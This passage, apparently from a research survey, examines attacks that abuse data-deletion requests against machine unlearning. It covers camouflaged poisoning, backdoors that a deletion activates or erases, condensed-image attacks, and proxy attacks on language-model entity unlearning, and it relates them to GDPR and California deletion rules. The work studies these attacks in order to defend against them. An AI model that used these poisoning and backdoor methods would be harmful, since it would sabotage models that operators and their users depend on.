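The defence worked best where the damage was worst. It raised the score on demographic groups from 0.28 to 0.78, compared with 0.85 before the attack, while the proxies rose only from 0.38 to 0.46. With general facts and NPO on Llama, the proxies rose from 0.29 to 0.59. They had scored 0.83 before any unlearning, so the defence undid more than half of the forgetting that the requester had asked for. On Qwen, the proxies recovered by at most 0.075.

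A simpler defence would be to test the model's answers after unlearning and repair any that have become worse. When Li and colleagues tried this on Llama with one question per entity, the test missed 25% to 35% of the targets that the overlap search had marked as vulnerable. With three questions, it missed 5% to 18%. Some of the missed targets may not have been damaged, since an overlap indicates only a risk. The simpler repair also restored the proxies more strongly.

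Both defences protect only what is on the list. In the experiments, the list contained the entire collection the targets came from, so it included every target. Neither defence would work against an adversary who could guess what a real provider had left off the list.

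## Adversaries who put data into the training set and later withdraw it

An adversary who can add records before training can design them so that deleting them does harm, instead of searching other people's data for harmful deletions. The adversary first contributes its records through the same channel as everyone else, and the operator trains on them. Later, when it chooses, the adversary asks for some or all of them to be deleted. Liu and colleagues call attacks of this kind preconditioned. The attack by Cohen and colleagues that reconstructs other people's records follows the same pattern, but the attacks below aim to damage or manipulate the model.

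### What a hash check can confirm

*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that checks deletion requests against hashes of the training records. The company that trains the model computes the hashes and gives them to the company that runs the service, which can then refuse any request that doesn't match, even if it never stored the data. This blocks requests to delete altered or invented records, which other attacks rely on.

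A planted record passes the check because the adversary submits the same file for training and for removal. The matching hash shows that the record was in the training set, but not how unlearning it will affect the model.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a stricter rule, under which people can withdraw only records they submitted. This would block the attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, where the attacker requests the deletion of clean records it never contributed. But an adversary who withdraws records it planted itself still satisfies the rule.

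### Condensed images

Ma and colleagues call their own method the unlearning usability attack. The attacker uses dataset condensation, which summarises many images in a few synthetic ones. Let $T$ be the images that the attacker knows, $M$ the synthetic images, and $\varphi_\theta$ a network with random weights $\theta$ that turns an image into a shorter list of features. The attacker adjusts the pixels of $M$ to minimize

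$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\varphi_\theta(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\varphi_\theta(m) \right\|^2.$$

The synthetic images then have nearly the same average features as the real ones, whichever random network computes the features. The attacker doesn't need to access the target model or know which unlearning method the operator uses. In the main tests, the attacker contributed 100 correctly labeled images, which is 0.17% of the training set for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.2% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

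Condensed images are very good training data when there is little else. A network trained on one condensed image per digit classified about 86% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 49% for one ordinary image per digit. In a full training set, condensed images have almost no effect on accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 89.5% with them and 89.7% without them.

Unlearning them is another matter. Ma and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three other approximate methods:

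- The first-order method moves the weights by the difference between the gradients on each deleted image and on a distorted copy of it.
- The second-order method also divides that difference by the curvature of the loss, much like an influence update.
- Amnesiac unlearning relies on a log of how each training batch changed the weights, and subtracts the changes from the batches that contained the deleted images.

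On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent on 100 ordinary images left accuracy at 89.4%, but gradient ascent on the 100 condensed images lowered it to 69.8%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of the information in the condensed images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the retain set still contains everything those images summarise, and a model trained without them is just as accurate. A more likely cause is that an approximate update does the most harm to retained examples that resemble the deleted ones, as Dolgova and Stich identified. A condensed image is designed to resemble a large part of its class, so pushing the model away from that image also pushes it away from the class.

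An operator who retrains would therefore lose nothing. The tests also put the operator at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues tuned each method on ordinary images, kept the same settings for the condensed ones, and didn't allow repair with the retained data. They ruled out repair because reusing other people's data for every request raises privacy concerns, but many operators would probably repair the model this way.

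### How much of other people's data the attacker needs

The attacker needs some images to condense. Ma and colleagues tested three situations. In the first, a dishonest developer leaks the entire training set. In the second, a few other contributors share their data, which gives the attacker between 1% and 10% of the training set. In the third, the attacker has none of the training data and condenses a different dataset. The table shows how much more test accuracy, in percentage points, the model lost when the attacker's images were deleted than when the same number of ordinary images were deleted.

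| Dataset and share known to the attacker | Gradient ascent | First-order | Second-order | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all | 23.0 | 38.8 | 47.3 | 54.7 |
| MNIST, 10% | 20.3 | 24.6 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| MNIST, 5% | 16.1 | 22.6 | 30.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST, 1% | 14.5 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10, all | 19.6 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 17.9 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 14.0 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 74.1 |
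| CIFAR-10, 2% | 11.4 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 76.6 |
| MNIST-M, none | 23.7 | 24.9 | 28.9 | 11.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, none | 6.0 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 22.0 |

Amnesiac unlearning reduced the CIFAR-10 model to guessing at every level of knowledge, so those results are little use for judging how much knowledge helps an attacker. With the other three methods, an attacker who had seen only 1% of MNIST or 2% of CIFAR-10 still did between 30% and 65% of the damage possible with the whole training set. More knowledge usually helped, but on Fashion-MNIST with the second-order method, the extra loss was 22.2 points for an attacker who knew 1% of the data and 14.1 points for one who knew 5%.

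In the MNIST-M test of "none", the attacker had never seen the training images but knew the digits well, because it condensed MNIST, and MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds. It also planted twice as many images as in the MNIST test. Tiny-ImageNet is a fairer test, because the attacker condensed CIFAR-10 pictures of similar things, such as cats, dogs and cars. It contributed 1% of the training images in that test, and the extra loss was much smaller. All the reported accuracies are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is what 300 test images would give, so an extra loss of 5.3 points may amount to only 16 images.

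Even so, this adversary does serious harm with write access and very little read access. Knowledge of the architecture also matters little. Ma and colleagues condensed images with three kinds of network and attacked each kind with all three sets, and gradient ascent cost the model between 31 and 41 points in every pairing. (The main test used one of these pairings and reported a loss of only about 20 points, a difference that Ma and colleagues don't explain.)

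The condensed images would be hard to filter out beforehand. Five automatic detectors caught none of them, though the same detectors caught between 57.5% and 100% of the images from three ordinary backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. A person might notice that the condensed images look synthetic. Ma and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when unlearning a record requires unusually large changes, or when accuracy on a validation set falls sharply after a deletion. The second check should catch this attack easily. An operator who kept the old weights could then discard the update and retrain, which would take more computation but wouldn't reduce accuracy.

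### Deletions that expose a poisoned image

Accuracy checks are of little use against camouflaged poisoning, which Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hidden Poison*. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image at a time the attacker chooses. In the paper's example, an attacker plants data so that a social network's filter for uploaded pictures will start to accept a damaging picture of a politician as safe shortly before an election.

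The attacker contributes two sets of images. Training on the poison set makes the model misclassify a target image, and training on the camouflage set cancels that effect. A model trained on both behaves normally and passes its tests. When the attacker withdraws the camouflage set, unlearning removes its effect and the model misclassifies the target image.

The cancellation is easiest to see in a classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ and loss $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score. For each poisoned record $(x, y)$, the attacker also contributes $(x, -y)$. Together they add

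$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

to the total loss, whatever the weights are, so training ignores the pair. Deleting the second record leaves the first one at full strength. This version is easy to spot, since the same image appears with both labels.

For neural networks, Di and colleagues keep all the labels correct and alter pixels by at most 16 steps out of 255. They choose the alterations $\Delta_i$ to the camouflage images $x_i$ so that training on them pulls the weights in the same direction as training on the target image $x^*$ with its true label $y^*$:

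$$\min_{\Delta}\; 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_w \ell(x^*, y^*),\; \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\Big).$$

The poison images come from the same calculation with the wrong label for the target.

This attack requires more knowledge than the usability attack. The attacker has to know the architecture and be able to calculate gradients on a trained model, for example by training one on the same data. However, Di and colleagues report that the images also work against other architectures. When they compared network types on CIFAR-10, the poison and camouflage each made up 0.6% of the training set, or 300 images. Both stages succeeded in one to four of five trials, depending on the network. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the attacker had to alter about 13% of the training images.

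Di and colleagues argue that low success rates are not much of an obstacle, because an attacker can rehearse privately and submit only a version that works. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of at least one success. But their trials varied the target image as well as the random starting point. If some images are harder to attack than others, an attacker with one particular target can't count on ten independent chances.

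Full retraining does not prevent this attack, because the attacker withdraws only the camouflage and the poison stays in the training set. Most of the experiments used full retraining as the unlearning method. The operator could investigate or remove everything else that the requester contributed, but an attacker with two accounts can avoid this by submitting the poison from one and the camouflage from the other. A better defence would be to make training resistant to the poison, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that later work found such defences against the poisoning method they used.

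### Slowing down certified unlearning

The attack by Marchant and colleagues pushes the running error total in Guo and colleagues' influence updates past the threshold for full retraining. Each update adds

$$\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta w\|\,\|X \Delta w\|,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of retained data, $\Delta w$ is the change in the weights, and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. Since $\Delta w$ appears twice, a deletion that moves the weights twice as far uses up the allowance four times as fast. The attacker therefore makes small changes to ordinary images so that removing them will move the weights as far as possible.

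In a test on the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, an attacker planted 20 images in the training set. The operator could normally handle 132 deletions before it had to retrain, but only about eight when the deletions came from the attacker. Across four datasets, the number of deletions before retraining fell by 67% to 94%, with planted data always below 1% of the training set. The models' initial accuracy hardly changed, so nothing looked wrong before the deletions began.

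Access to other people's data again helped the attacker very little. On the full MNIST dataset, an attacker with the training data and the model's state forced retraining after an average of 18.5 removal requests, while one who knew only the architecture and had similar data needed 19.0.

In a longer test with 500 planted images, about 4% of the two-digit training set, the share of requests that triggered retraining rose from 0.66% to 7.7%. If retraining takes 1,000 times as long as an update, the attack raises the average time per request from about eight times that of an update to about 78 times. This is still less than a tenth of the time needed to retrain for every request. With less noise in the original training, more than half of the attacker's requests triggered retraining, and most of the advantage of fast updates disappeared.

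Some exact methods, such as those for linear regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, are immune because they remove a record with a fixed calculation that the attacker can't slow down. An operator who relies on approximate updates can make the model less sensitive to individual records by strengthening regularization, which penalises large weights. In the two-digit test, this raised the interval under attack from eight requests to 512 but lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%. All the experiments used logistic regression, so they don't show how the attack would work on deep networks.

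### Backdoors that a deletion activates

Camouflage can also hide a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer to any input that carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) does this without access to the model or outside data. The attacker adds the trigger to some images and gives them the wrong label, then adds the trigger and faint random noise to other images and labels those correctly. Because the two sets give contradictory evidence about the trigger, it has little effect until the attacker withdraws the noisy images.

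On CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard trigger, the backdoor worked 17.7% of the time before the deletion. It worked every time in a model trained only on the clean data and the wrongly labelled images, which is the model that full retraining would produce after the deletion.

An attacker who lacks access has to plant more data. Alam and colleagues used five noisy images for every wrongly labelled one. The planted images amounted to 6% of the clean data for the checkerboard trigger and 60% for a subtler trigger that warps the whole picture. Hardly any contributor could supply the 60% unnoticed. The wrong labels may also expose the attacker.

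In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, all the labels are correct and the attacker plants less data. The attacker trains two image generators on its own surrogate models, which imitate both the training and the unlearning. One generator adds triggers to images of the target class, and the other turns images of other classes into camouflage. On CIFAR-10, the triggered images made up 1% of the training set and the camouflage images 3%. The attacker then withdrew 250 of the roughly 1,500 camouflage images.

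| Unlearning method | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, two shards | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| PUMA | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| First-order | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

PUMA is an approximate method that reweights the remaining data to make up for what the operator removed. Accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points with the two approximate methods, and a drop that large would alert most operators. It fell by less than one point with SISA.

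The SISA result suggests that exact unlearning doesn't help here either, but it is hard to reconcile with another experiment. When Zhao and colleagues planted only about 250 camouflage images, the backdoor worked only 35% of the time before any deletion. Withdrawing 250 of 1,500 camouflage images leaves about 1,250, which should be enough to keep the backdoor suppressed after retraining. The 250 withdrawn images may have done most of the masking, since the attacker simulates a deletion when designing them.

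### Backdoors that a deletion erases

An attacker may also want to remove a backdoor after using it, so that an audit finds nothing. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this a revocable backdoor in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*. The attacker uses a surrogate model to design a trigger that should work reliably after training and stop working after a small deletion. When an adjustment that serves one of these aims would harm the other, the method removes part of the conflict with the same kind of projection that Li and colleagues use in their defence.

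The attacker altered 2,500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (5%) without changing their correct labels, and later withdrew 250 of them. Before the deletion, the trigger worked 98.4% of the time. Afterwards it worked 25.1% of the time with the first-order method and 4.4% with UnrollSGD, another approximate method. The deletion therefore made the trigger less effective, but it left a new trace of the attack, because accuracy fell from 94.3% to 90.1% with the first-order method and to 82.9% with UnrollSGD.

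Song and colleagues tested only approximate unlearning, but their other results indicate that a fully retrained model would almost certainly keep the backdoor. The deletion leaves 2,250 altered images, or about 4.5% of the training set. Models trained with 3% altered images responded to the trigger 89.9% of the time, and those trained with only 0.5% did so 69.7% of the time. *Potion* (2024), a study of how to clean poisoned models, similarly finds that when an operator identifies and removes only part of the poison, retraining on the remaining data brings the trigger back.

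Full retraining thus prevents the attacker from hiding the evidence, but it leaves users exposed to the backdoor. To erase the backdoor from a retrained model, the attacker would have to withdraw nearly all of its images, and a request to delete 2,500 images is more likely to attract attention than one for 250.

### Can one contributor matter in a large system?

All these attacks depend on the share of the training data that the adversary can supply.

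| Attack | Planted data | What the adversary needs to know | Does full retraining prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning usability attack | 0.17% to 2% | A little of the training data, or similar data | Yes |
| Camouflaged poisoning | 0.4% to 3% on CIFAR-10, about 13% on Imagenette | The architecture and the gradients of a trained model | No |
| Slowing certified unlearning | Under 1% in the main tests | The architecture and similar data | Yes, at the highest cost per request |
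| Backdoor activated by deletion, some labels wrong | 6% to 60% of the clean data | Nothing beyond its own data | No |
| Backdoor activated by deletion, labels correct | 4% | Similar data and a surrogate model | Probably not |
| Backdoor erased by deletion | 5% | Similar data and a surrogate model | Yes, but the backdoor remains |

An adversary among millions of contributors may be unable to plant enough records for the attack to work. Most of the experiments used training sets of 60,000 images or fewer, whereas in a collection of ten million photographs, 0.2% is 20,000 and 4% is 400,000. Marchant and colleagues also point out that a model trained on more data depends less on any single record. Their results fit this, since the attack shortened the interval by 94% on the two-digit subset of MNIST but by 74% on the full dataset, which is about five times as large.

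Marchant and colleagues reply that an attacker can create fake accounts. Each account would contribute a modest number of records and later make a modest deletion request. This gets around limits on individual contributors, but the attacker still has to supply the same total number of records, and an operator could look for many accounts asking for deletion at about the same time.

Large operators also don't collect everything that an attacker publishes. Di and colleagues tested whether the attack would still work by randomly deleting some of the planted images before training. It succeeded in four of five trials with 30% of the images missing, but in only one of five with 10% missing. The attack can therefore work without the complete set, but there were too few trials to show a trend.

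A stronger reply is that many organisations adapt an existing model with their own dataset, which is much smaller than ten million records. A few hundred planted records can be a substantial share of it. Di and colleagues tested a version of this in which the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using data that included the attacker's images. Both stages of the attack succeeded in six or seven of ten trials.

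## Which deployments correspond to which settings

An attack through deletion requests works only if the operator changes the model in response to a request, and few operators do. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen describe current unlearning methods as not yet suitable for large-scale deployment. The published attacks are experiments on models that researchers trained or downloaded. Many of the settings below therefore describe systems that operators could build, or existing systems that they could add unlearning to.

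### What the law asks of a trained model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, summarizes the right to erasure in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand erasure on six grounds, for example because they have withdrawn consent or the operator no longer needs the data. The operator can refuse on five other grounds, including freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. It has one month to respond and can take two more if it informs the requester.

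Applying this to weights is harder. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) expects regulators to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. If an operator trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator can order the operator to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model. The regulator may also consider that the operator could retrain the model.

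In its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB concedes that operators cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. For sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, it wants them to clean their datasets and filter the model's outputs. It mentions unlearning only as something to consider in the longer term. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) calls the draft unusually candid about this.

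California has gone further in its definitions. Since 1 January 2025, its privacy law has recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. In a memo, the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024), presented an earlier version of the bill as underscoring what the law already covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* describes a continuing dispute over whether language models contain such information. If they do, a deletion request could in principle apply to the weights, but the new definition doesn't specify how an operator would remove anything from them.

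### Bulk requests and ordinary ones

California also has the clearest example of a bulk channel. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* explains that one verifiable request directs every data broker to delete what it holds about a person. Data brokers are businesses that collect and sell information people didn't give them directly. By July 2026, more than 325,000 people had signed up and the platform covered over 600 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Since August, brokers have had to retrieve the requests at least every 45 days, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*.

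DROP places no duty on AI companies that aren't data brokers. But if a model provider used a similar channel, an adversary with 100 identities would account for about 0.03% of 325,000 requests, so its requests would be hard to notice. If the provider updated its model only once every 45 days, though, the adversary might have to wait weeks to see the effect of its requests.

Most organisations receive far fewer requests. In the EDPB's survey of 764 organisations, the majority had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. More than half of those surveyed were public bodies, so the figures may not apply to a large AI company. In California, close to 150 of about 570 registered data brokers reported no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. An operator that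 receives so few requests would probably notice if an adversary sent 25 in a week, and the adversary's share of all removals would be close to 100%.

People can sometimes file deletion requests for others. Seven of the regulators in the EDPB's survey noted that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians were overrepresented among requesters. California lets consumers authorise an agent to file for them.

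### What the operator does with the request

An output filter doesn't change the weights, so removal requests can't damage them, although a false request might stop the service from discussing somebody. If the operator deletes the stored record and trains the next model without it, the effect is the same as handling removals in one large batch by full retraining. Attacks on gradient ascent and other approximate updates then fail, but an adversary can still benefit from camouflaged poisoning or from removing irreplaceable records. Only an operator that updates the running model approximately is exposed to the full range of attacks.

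Deleting stored copies is itself unreliable. The EDPB found that half of the regulators who responded raised concerns about personal data in backups. An operator who trains models also has to worry about old weights and the intermediate weights that SISA saves, because both depend on the deleted record.

### The nine combinations

Jasiorski and colleagues match output-aware adversaries with people who can query a black-box model, and parameter-aware adversaries with people who have an administrator's access. They remark that some combinations make no practical sense, without naming them. Each of the nine has at least one plausible case:

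| | Blind | Known training set | Selected training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System-agnostic** | A patient in a study whose model never leaves the hospital | The supplier of a dataset that a company licensed for an internal model | The author of web pages that a company collects for an internal model |
| **Output-aware** | A customer of a paid query service | A customer of a service trained on a public dataset | A user of a photo service that trains on uploads |
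| **Parameter-aware** | Someone who downloads published weights but doesn't have the data | An administrator, or someone who downloads both weights and data | A participant in federated learning |

The system-agnostic, blind setting makes the least sense for an attacker, who can neither choose harmful deletions nor see whether they worked. It describes ordinary requesters quite well, if someone who knows only their own record still counts as blind.

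A system-agnostic adversary also has little use for a backdoor. It can design one without seeing the model, as Alam and colleagues showed, but it benefits only if somebody submits an input containing the trigger.

The next table gives the practical conditions for eight deployments. The last column assumes that operators continue to prefer filters and later retraining, except in deployments defined by unlearning.

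| Deployment | Who could file, and how much | What the operator could check | Does the running model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid query service | People whose data it used, usually a few records each | Identity, and sometimes whether the data was in the training set | Probably not |
| Published weights | The same people, ideally before release | The same | Downloaded copies never change, but a later release may |
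| Administrator or other insider | Staff who handle requests, for as many as pass through their hands | Logs of requests and deletions | Only if the operator already unlearns |
| Federated learning | Each participant, up to all of its own data | Who the participant is, but not the data itself | Possibly, if training continues |
| Model trained on a public dataset | People in the dataset, or anyone with a copy if nobody checks ownership | An exact match with the dataset | Probably not |
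| Medical study | Each participant, for one person's data | Identity and participation | Probably not, and the operator may refuse |
| Guild or agent | One organisation, for hundreds or thousands of people | Each person's authorisation | Probably not, unless the operator agrees to it |
| Removal of named entities | Anyone entitled to ask, for one or more eligible entities | Whether the entity is eligible | Yes, by design |

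### Query services and published weights

A customer of a paid service usually doesn't know what the model was trained on, but transparency could change that. The EDPB suggests that operators publish an updated list of the websites they scraped, and in its earlier opinion it suggested that they describe all the datasets they used. These disclosures would help people decide whether to object, but they would also give a blind adversary some knowledge of the training set.

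Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a service that promises to unlearn immediately after every request. Alice tests the model and decides not to ask for deletion. A few weeks and several updates later, she learns that the model is repeating her personal information and requests its removal. An adversary could also wait and react to the model's outputs before requesting deletion.

In Cianfarani and Cohen's second example, a company lets people query a model before it publishes the weights. It collects deletion requests during this period, then processes them together and releases the resulting model. Bob finds nothing about himself while he can query the model, but the released model reveals his information and he has no remedy. This could happen without an attack. Cianfarani and Cohen cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, who removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference and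 found that other records became more vulnerable.

An adversary in Bob's position is output-aware while it can make removal requests and becomes parameter-aware only after it can no longer make them. The published weights help it if the company plans another release or keeps updating a hosted copy. Li and colleagues' white-box attack needs this arrangement, because the adversary uses open weights to plan its requests and the provider must then carry them out on the same model.

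### Insiders and federated participants

An administrator who can change the weights can damage the model without deletion requests. The parameter-aware setting therefore mainly fits an insider who can only read the weights, or one who wants sabotage to look like legal compliance. Not every insider knows the training data. In the cloud arrangement that Hu and colleagues study, the provider's staff would have the weights but not the training set, so they would be parameter-aware and blind.

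Staff who handle the requests may be a bigger risk. Seventeen regulators in the EDPB's survey found organisations with missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures for erasure, and some found that organisations commonly process requests entirely by hand. An employee could invent, suppress or alter requests, much like the sequential adversary of Zhao and colleagues. Some organisations use software that automatically records each deletion, which would let an auditor compare deletions with the requests received.

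In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends everyone the current weights, each participant trains them further on its own records, and the server averages the results:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_t^{(i)}.$$

Here $w_t^{(i)}$ are participant $i$'s weights after local training in round $t$, $n_i$ is the number of records it holds, and $n$ is the total over all $N$ participants. A participant can therefore read the shared weights before and after every update and add any data it likes to the training set, but it can't see anyone else's records.

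In federated learning, a participant can erase a record from its own computer at once, but the record has influenced the shared weights in every round since the participant first used it. Exact unlearning requires going back to the weights from before that first round and repeating the training with every participant's help. The server also has no stored records to check a deletion request against. It could collect hashes of all records before training begins, but a participant who planted a harmful record would register that record's hash too.

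A participant can also control a large share of the data. If ten hospitals contribute equally, one of them can plant 4% of the training set by altering 40% of its own images. With a million phones contributing equally, each supplies only a millionth of the data. The camouflaged backdoor in *BadFU* uses this setting.

### Public datasets, patients and guilds

Anyone with a copy of CIFAR-10 knows the training set of a model trained only on it. Even without access to that model, an adversary can plan its removal requests on a substitute model. A hash check helps little because the adversary has the exact files. The operator has to establish whether the requester has any right to the record, which may be difficult for a photograph with no name attached.

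Anyone can also add training data by publishing a web page for crawlers to collect, and can later withdraw the page without filing a deletion request or having their identity checked. The EDPB recommends that operators exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect. An adversary could put poisoned images on one site and camouflage on another, then close the second site to crawlers before the operator gathers data for its next model. The attack would fail if the operator reused its old copy of the second site. The camouflage experiments didn't test this form of the attack.

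An adversary in the medical study can do very little. Participants don't know each other, so an adversary would have to find 24 strangers to assemble even 25 requests. A single deletion would matter mainly if it removed the only patient with a rare condition. The operator may also be able to refuse deletion requests. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the new guidelines explain when research can limit the rights to erasure and objection.

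A writers' guild has the coordination that patients lack. Cianfarani and Cohen relate their work to data strikes, in which people withhold data from technology companies to gain influence over them. The guild's members may be entitled to withdraw their books, and their only aim may be to weaken the model. They would probably rely on copyright or a contract, because the right to erasure covers personal data, not novels.

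An agent's motives are harder to judge. If a firm has permission to file removal requests for 10,000 people, the operator can verify every permission and still not know why the firm sent a particular 500 requests first.

### Where the published attacks fit

The last column of the table gives the strictest check that each attack could pass. The weakest check accepts any data the requester submits, a stronger one requires the record to be in the training set, and the strictest also requires that the requester supplied that record.

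| Attack | Removals | Knowledge of the system | Knowledge of the training set | Strictest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasiorski and colleagues, worst logits | 25 | Outputs are enough | Known | In the training set |
| Hu and colleagues | 40 to 2,000 altered images | Outputs | Known in part | None |
| Huang and colleagues, white-box | 10 to 100 altered images | Weights | Known in part | Similar to a training image |
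| Huang and colleagues, black-box | 10 to 100, after thousands of trial deletions | Loss after each trial | Known in part, or blind | None |
| Xu and colleagues | 25 to 300 requests in sequence | None | Blind | In the training set |
| Cianfarani and Cohen, recalculated values | 9,000 of 25,000 | None needed | Known | In the training set |
| Qian and colleagues | A chosen set of real records | Weights or a substitute | Known | In the training set |
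| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 5% of the training set | Weights or a substitute | Known | In the training set, if the text is unaltered |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 16 entities per target | Weights or a related model | Blind | Entity is eligible |
| Gupta and colleagues | About half the dataset | Every shard's model | Known | In the training set |
| Cohen and colleagues | 600,000 in one example | Every published output | Selected | Requester's own record |
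| Ma and colleagues | 100 in the main tests | None | Selected, and known in part | Requester's own record |
| Marchant and colleagues | Under 1% of the training set in the main tests | Architecture | Selected, with similar data | Requester's own record |
| Di and colleagues | About 300 in one CIFAR-10 test | Architecture and a trained copy | Selected | Requester's own record |
| Alam and colleagues | 5% to 50% of the clean data | None | Selected | Requester's own record |
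| *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* | 250 | A surrogate model | Selected, with similar data | Requester's own record |
| Song and colleagues | 250 | A surrogate model | Selected, with similar data | Requester's own record |

All seven attacks that pass the strictest check involve planted data. Checking ownership would block the other ten unless the adversary could recruit or impersonate the owners of the records it wants to remove. In the attack by Cianfarani and Cohen, there could be thousands of these owners.

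Far fewer attacks apply to an operator who checks ownership and handles deletions only by leaving the records out of its next model. The attacks by Ma, Marchant, Song and their colleagues require an update other than full retraining, and the one by Cohen and colleagues requires a long series of releases. That leaves the camouflaged attacks by Di and colleagues, Alam and colleagues, and probably *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*. Like other attacks that use planted data, these are most plausible against a small training set.

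### What a request may contain

In many language-model unlearning methods, the requester supplies the text that the model should forget. *From Anchors to Supervision* warns that this text may be sensitive and could leak, may contain another user's data, or may hide a trigger that damages the model or makes the forgetting reversible. The paper therefore proposes accepting only a name or a short description.

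Even then, the unlearning can do a lot of damage. In the test on famous people, unlearning with negative preference optimization lowered the model's score on trivia questions from 0.41 to 0.17, although its score on the MMLU exam barely changed. The source of the material may be partly responsible. When gradient ascent was combined with ordinary descent, the name-only system lowered the score on the named people from 0.68 to 0.49 and the trivia score to 0.25. Material that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia pages lowered them to 0.53 and 0.37, so the model forgot slightly less about the named people but its trivia score suffered much less.

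The name-only system also doesn't check whether the information the model recalls is correct. An adversary who planted many pages linking a person to a rival might therefore influence what the operator treats as knowledge about that person, though this is untested.

An adversary can also abuse the choice of name, as the proxy attack of Li and colleagues shows. A list of eligible names limits whom an adversary can name, but doesn't protect everyone else. An output filter for the same names would avoid this harm because it wouldn't alter the representations that different entities share. But filters don't protect published weights, since anyone can run the model without the filter.

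Operators could instead ask for evidence. The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model repeats their personal data and explain how to reproduce it, so that the operator can test suitable unlearning techniques. Requiring this evidence would exclude requests about data that the model doesn't reveal, and anyone without query access would struggle to provide it. An adversary could still provide it after planting the same text many times to make the model memorise it.

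Operators can demand only limited proof from someone who requests deletion. For sensitive data in a training set, the EDPB wants operators to delete on request if there is a "plausible indication" that the data is sensitive. This standard is easy to meet, and operators often can't apply a much stricter one because they may not know exactly whose data they scraped.

The EDPB suggests waiting for a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights first. Waiting also defends against adversarial deletions, because the adversary has no model to query and its deletions don't trigger an update that could go wrong. But ordinary people would have to decide whether to request deletion before they could find out what the model reveals about them.
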